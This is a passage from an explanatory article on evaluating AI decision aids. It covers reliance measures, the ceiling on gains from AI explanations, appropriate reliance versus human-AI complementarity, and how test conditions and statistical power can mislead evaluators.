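The AI should decide alone if k is below about 1.2. The display is the best choice if k is between 1.2 and 4.4, and above 4.4 people should see the AI's answer without the display. The choice also depends on how often the AI is right. The break-even accuracy here, calculated as for the medical students, is about 47%.

Some displays avoid this trade-off, and they can be identified by scoring accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways for an AI to help people check facts, using cases in which the AI was not very confident. Some displays improved accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. Showing only the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results, raised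 accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and hardly changed it when the AI was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it).

### How much room there is to improve

A gain of five points is impressive if people could have gained at most six, but less so if they could have gained thirty. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use decision theory to estimate the most that people could gain. They compare three scores:

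- The baseline is the best score someone could get by giving the same answer every time.
- The ceiling is the score of an ideal user, who knows exactly how the details of each case relate to the outcome.
- The actual score is what people achieve, measured with and without the display.

Suppose the baseline is 60%, the ceiling is 85%, and people score 70% without the display and 74% with it. The display added 4 of a possible 15 points. If the ceiling were 72%, no display could add more than 2 points, and the organisation could skip the test.

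An explanation that the software calculates from inputs the user can already see does not raise the ceiling. An ideal user would not need it, so it can help only by drawing attention to something a real person would overlook. To estimate how much people overlook, Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate the best score an ideal reader could achieve from people's unaided decisions alone and compare it with the ceiling. This is similar to calculating v(A|H), the value an AI's output could add to what a person knows.

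They applied the method to the hotel reviews and to a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. For the hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions reflected little of the available information, and explanations helped. For the product reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. A small pilot without explanations would have predicted this result.

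Private information makes the ceiling harder to calculate. If researchers use only the model's data, a manager who knows about a spreading video may score above the supposed maximum. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest adding people's unaided decisions to the data and calculating the ceiling again. If it rises, people know something that the model does not use, and the higher figure is the one to use.

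Even the higher figure may be too low, because a decision reveals only part of what someone knows. If the manager chooses "order more", nobody can tell whether she expects to sell 110 bottles or 160. The estimate can also be too high when cases are very detailed, because a computer can then find a rule that fits every past case but fails on new ones. To guard against this, the researchers group similar cases and check the rule on cases they held back.

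The ceiling shows how much decisions could improve, but not which display will improve them. A sentence disclosing the AI's inputs is the same in every case, and an ideal user already knows what it says, so by this measure it has no value. Yet it reduced real people's errors by 25% in the forecasting experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

In the invented test, the people with the display seem to have relied on the AI both too much and too little. They accepted 62% of the wrong advice, which many researchers would call over-reliance, but they also did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in earlier research and resolves it by separating how often people follow the AI from how well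 they choose when to follow it.

Suppose a manager and a model disagree about whether to order more of each of 300 products. The manager has seen 100 of them trending online, and she is right about 80 of those. The model is right about 180 of the other 200. She follows the model on 60 of the trending products and 180 of the others, but within either group she can't tell good advice from bad.

| Policy | Expected right decisions out of 300 |
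|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 200 |
| The manager's actual choices | 208 |
| Follow the model 240 times, in the best cases | 236 |
| Follow the model only on the 200 other products | 260 |

The manager falls 52 short of the best policy. She loses 24 of these because she follows the model 240 times instead of 200, and the other 28 because she follows it on the wrong products. A display that only made her more sceptical of the model could not recover those 28.

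Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed another task from the study by Bansal and colleagues, which used law-school admission questions, and found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal. This hurt their performance very little compared with following it on the wrong questions, so they needed help telling its good answers from its bad ones more than they needed a general warning to rely on it less.

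### What measures of reliance count

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis found three approaches among 22 studies. Ten studies compared the final decision with the advice, so accepting wrong advice always counted as over-reliance. Another ten looked at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. The remaining two distinguished all eight combinations of whether the first answer, the advice and the final decision were right.

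These approaches can give different results for the same decision. If a person and an AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the first approach counts over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing. The second approach leaves the case out. It uses two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

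For the radiologists who read knee scans, relative AI reliance was 16% (46 of 284) and relative self-reliance was 91% (202 of 223). A single figure for how often they followed the AI would not have shown this difference.

In the review, 13 studies measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance, and few looked at how reliance changes over time. Evaluators can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the number of cases in each of the eight combinations, so others can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

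Averages can hide differences between people too. In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues found that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. One strong team relied on the AI too little and one weak team relied on it too much, so their average reliance could look well calibrated.

### Good reliance without a joint gain

Campagner and colleagues call reliance appropriate if both rates are above 50%. That means people switch to correct advice more often than they reject it and, when the advice is wrong, keep their own correct answers more often than they give them up. Meeting this standard does not guarantee complementarity.

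Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 400 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 300, and she switches to its answer on 180 of them (60%). She is right on the other 100 and keeps her answer on 90 (90%). At these rates her reliance is appropriate, but compared with the AI alone, she gains 90 right answers and loses 120, a net loss of 30.

Campagner and colleagues prove that appropriate reliance is enough under extra conditions. One is that people give up their own right answers exactly as often as they reject right advice. Another is that the AI is more accurate overall, but people give up their own right answers more often than they reject right advice. In both cases, if people abandon an answer they share with the AI, they must also be right to do so at least half the time.

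Two of the eight conditions in the theorem do not work as printed. The example above meets one of them, because the person rejects correct advice more often than she gives up her own correct answers (120 times against 10) and correctly switches more often than she correctly refuses to (180 against 90). Yet she and the AI do worse together than the AI alone.

People can also achieve complementarity without appropriate reliance. When clinicians assessing videos of ulcerative colitis were wrong at first and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer in 345 of 519 cases, so they failed the test for appropriate reliance. But they were right 84% of the time with the AI, compared with 83% for clinicians alone and 80% for the AI alone. An organisation that wants complementarity should therefore measure it directly, and use the reliance rates to work out why it did or did not occur.

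### How a test can mislead

Even a well-scored test can give the wrong answer if its conditions differ from those at work. Six problems are common, and most push the result in a predictable direction:

- Using stated trust as the outcome usually makes explanations look better than they are, because people can like them without deciding any better. The error can also go the other way. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.
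- An AI that makes more errors in the test than at work makes displays that increase acceptance look too harmful. If the AI in the invented test were wrong half the time and people behaved the same way, the display's benefit would fall from 5.0 points to 0.4. An AI with too few errors has the opposite effect.
- A task without private information understates the benefit of input disclosure. It also hides any harm from written reasoning that distracts people from what they know.
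- Novices usually make the AI's answer look more helpful than it would be to experts, and make over-reliance look more common. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable to it. Novices also have less private information, so they understate what experts could add.
- A test without feedback can overstate a display's lasting benefit if people at work would soon learn the same thing from results. In the house-price experiment, people with feedback worked out for themselves which facts to use.
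- Too few cases of wrong advice make harm easy to miss, so the display looks safer than it is.

Unrealistic error rates also change how people behave. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that radiologists missed more cancers in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, than in a test set where it was common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling data, who missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. If the same is true of AI errors, people will catch more of them in a test full of errors than at work. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found little over-reliance and suggests that this may have been because its AI was unreliable.

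A test can easily include too little wrong advice to detect the harm a display does. In the invented test, the display raises acceptance of right advice by 8 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 12. With 300 decisions in each group, 240 would involve right advice and only 60 wrong advice. If the decisions were independent, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level, but only about a 26% chance of detecting the harm. The evaluator might then report that the display helps when the AI is right and makes no significant difference when it is wrong.

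For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, each group would need about 265 decisions with wrong advice, or more than 1,300 decisions in all. Decisions by the same person are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Recruiting more people is better than giving each person more wrong advice, because it keeps the error rate realistic. But if the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, each group would need more than 13,000 decisions. Few organisations can run a test that large, so they will have to add errors to the test and assume that people will catch a smaller share of errors at work.
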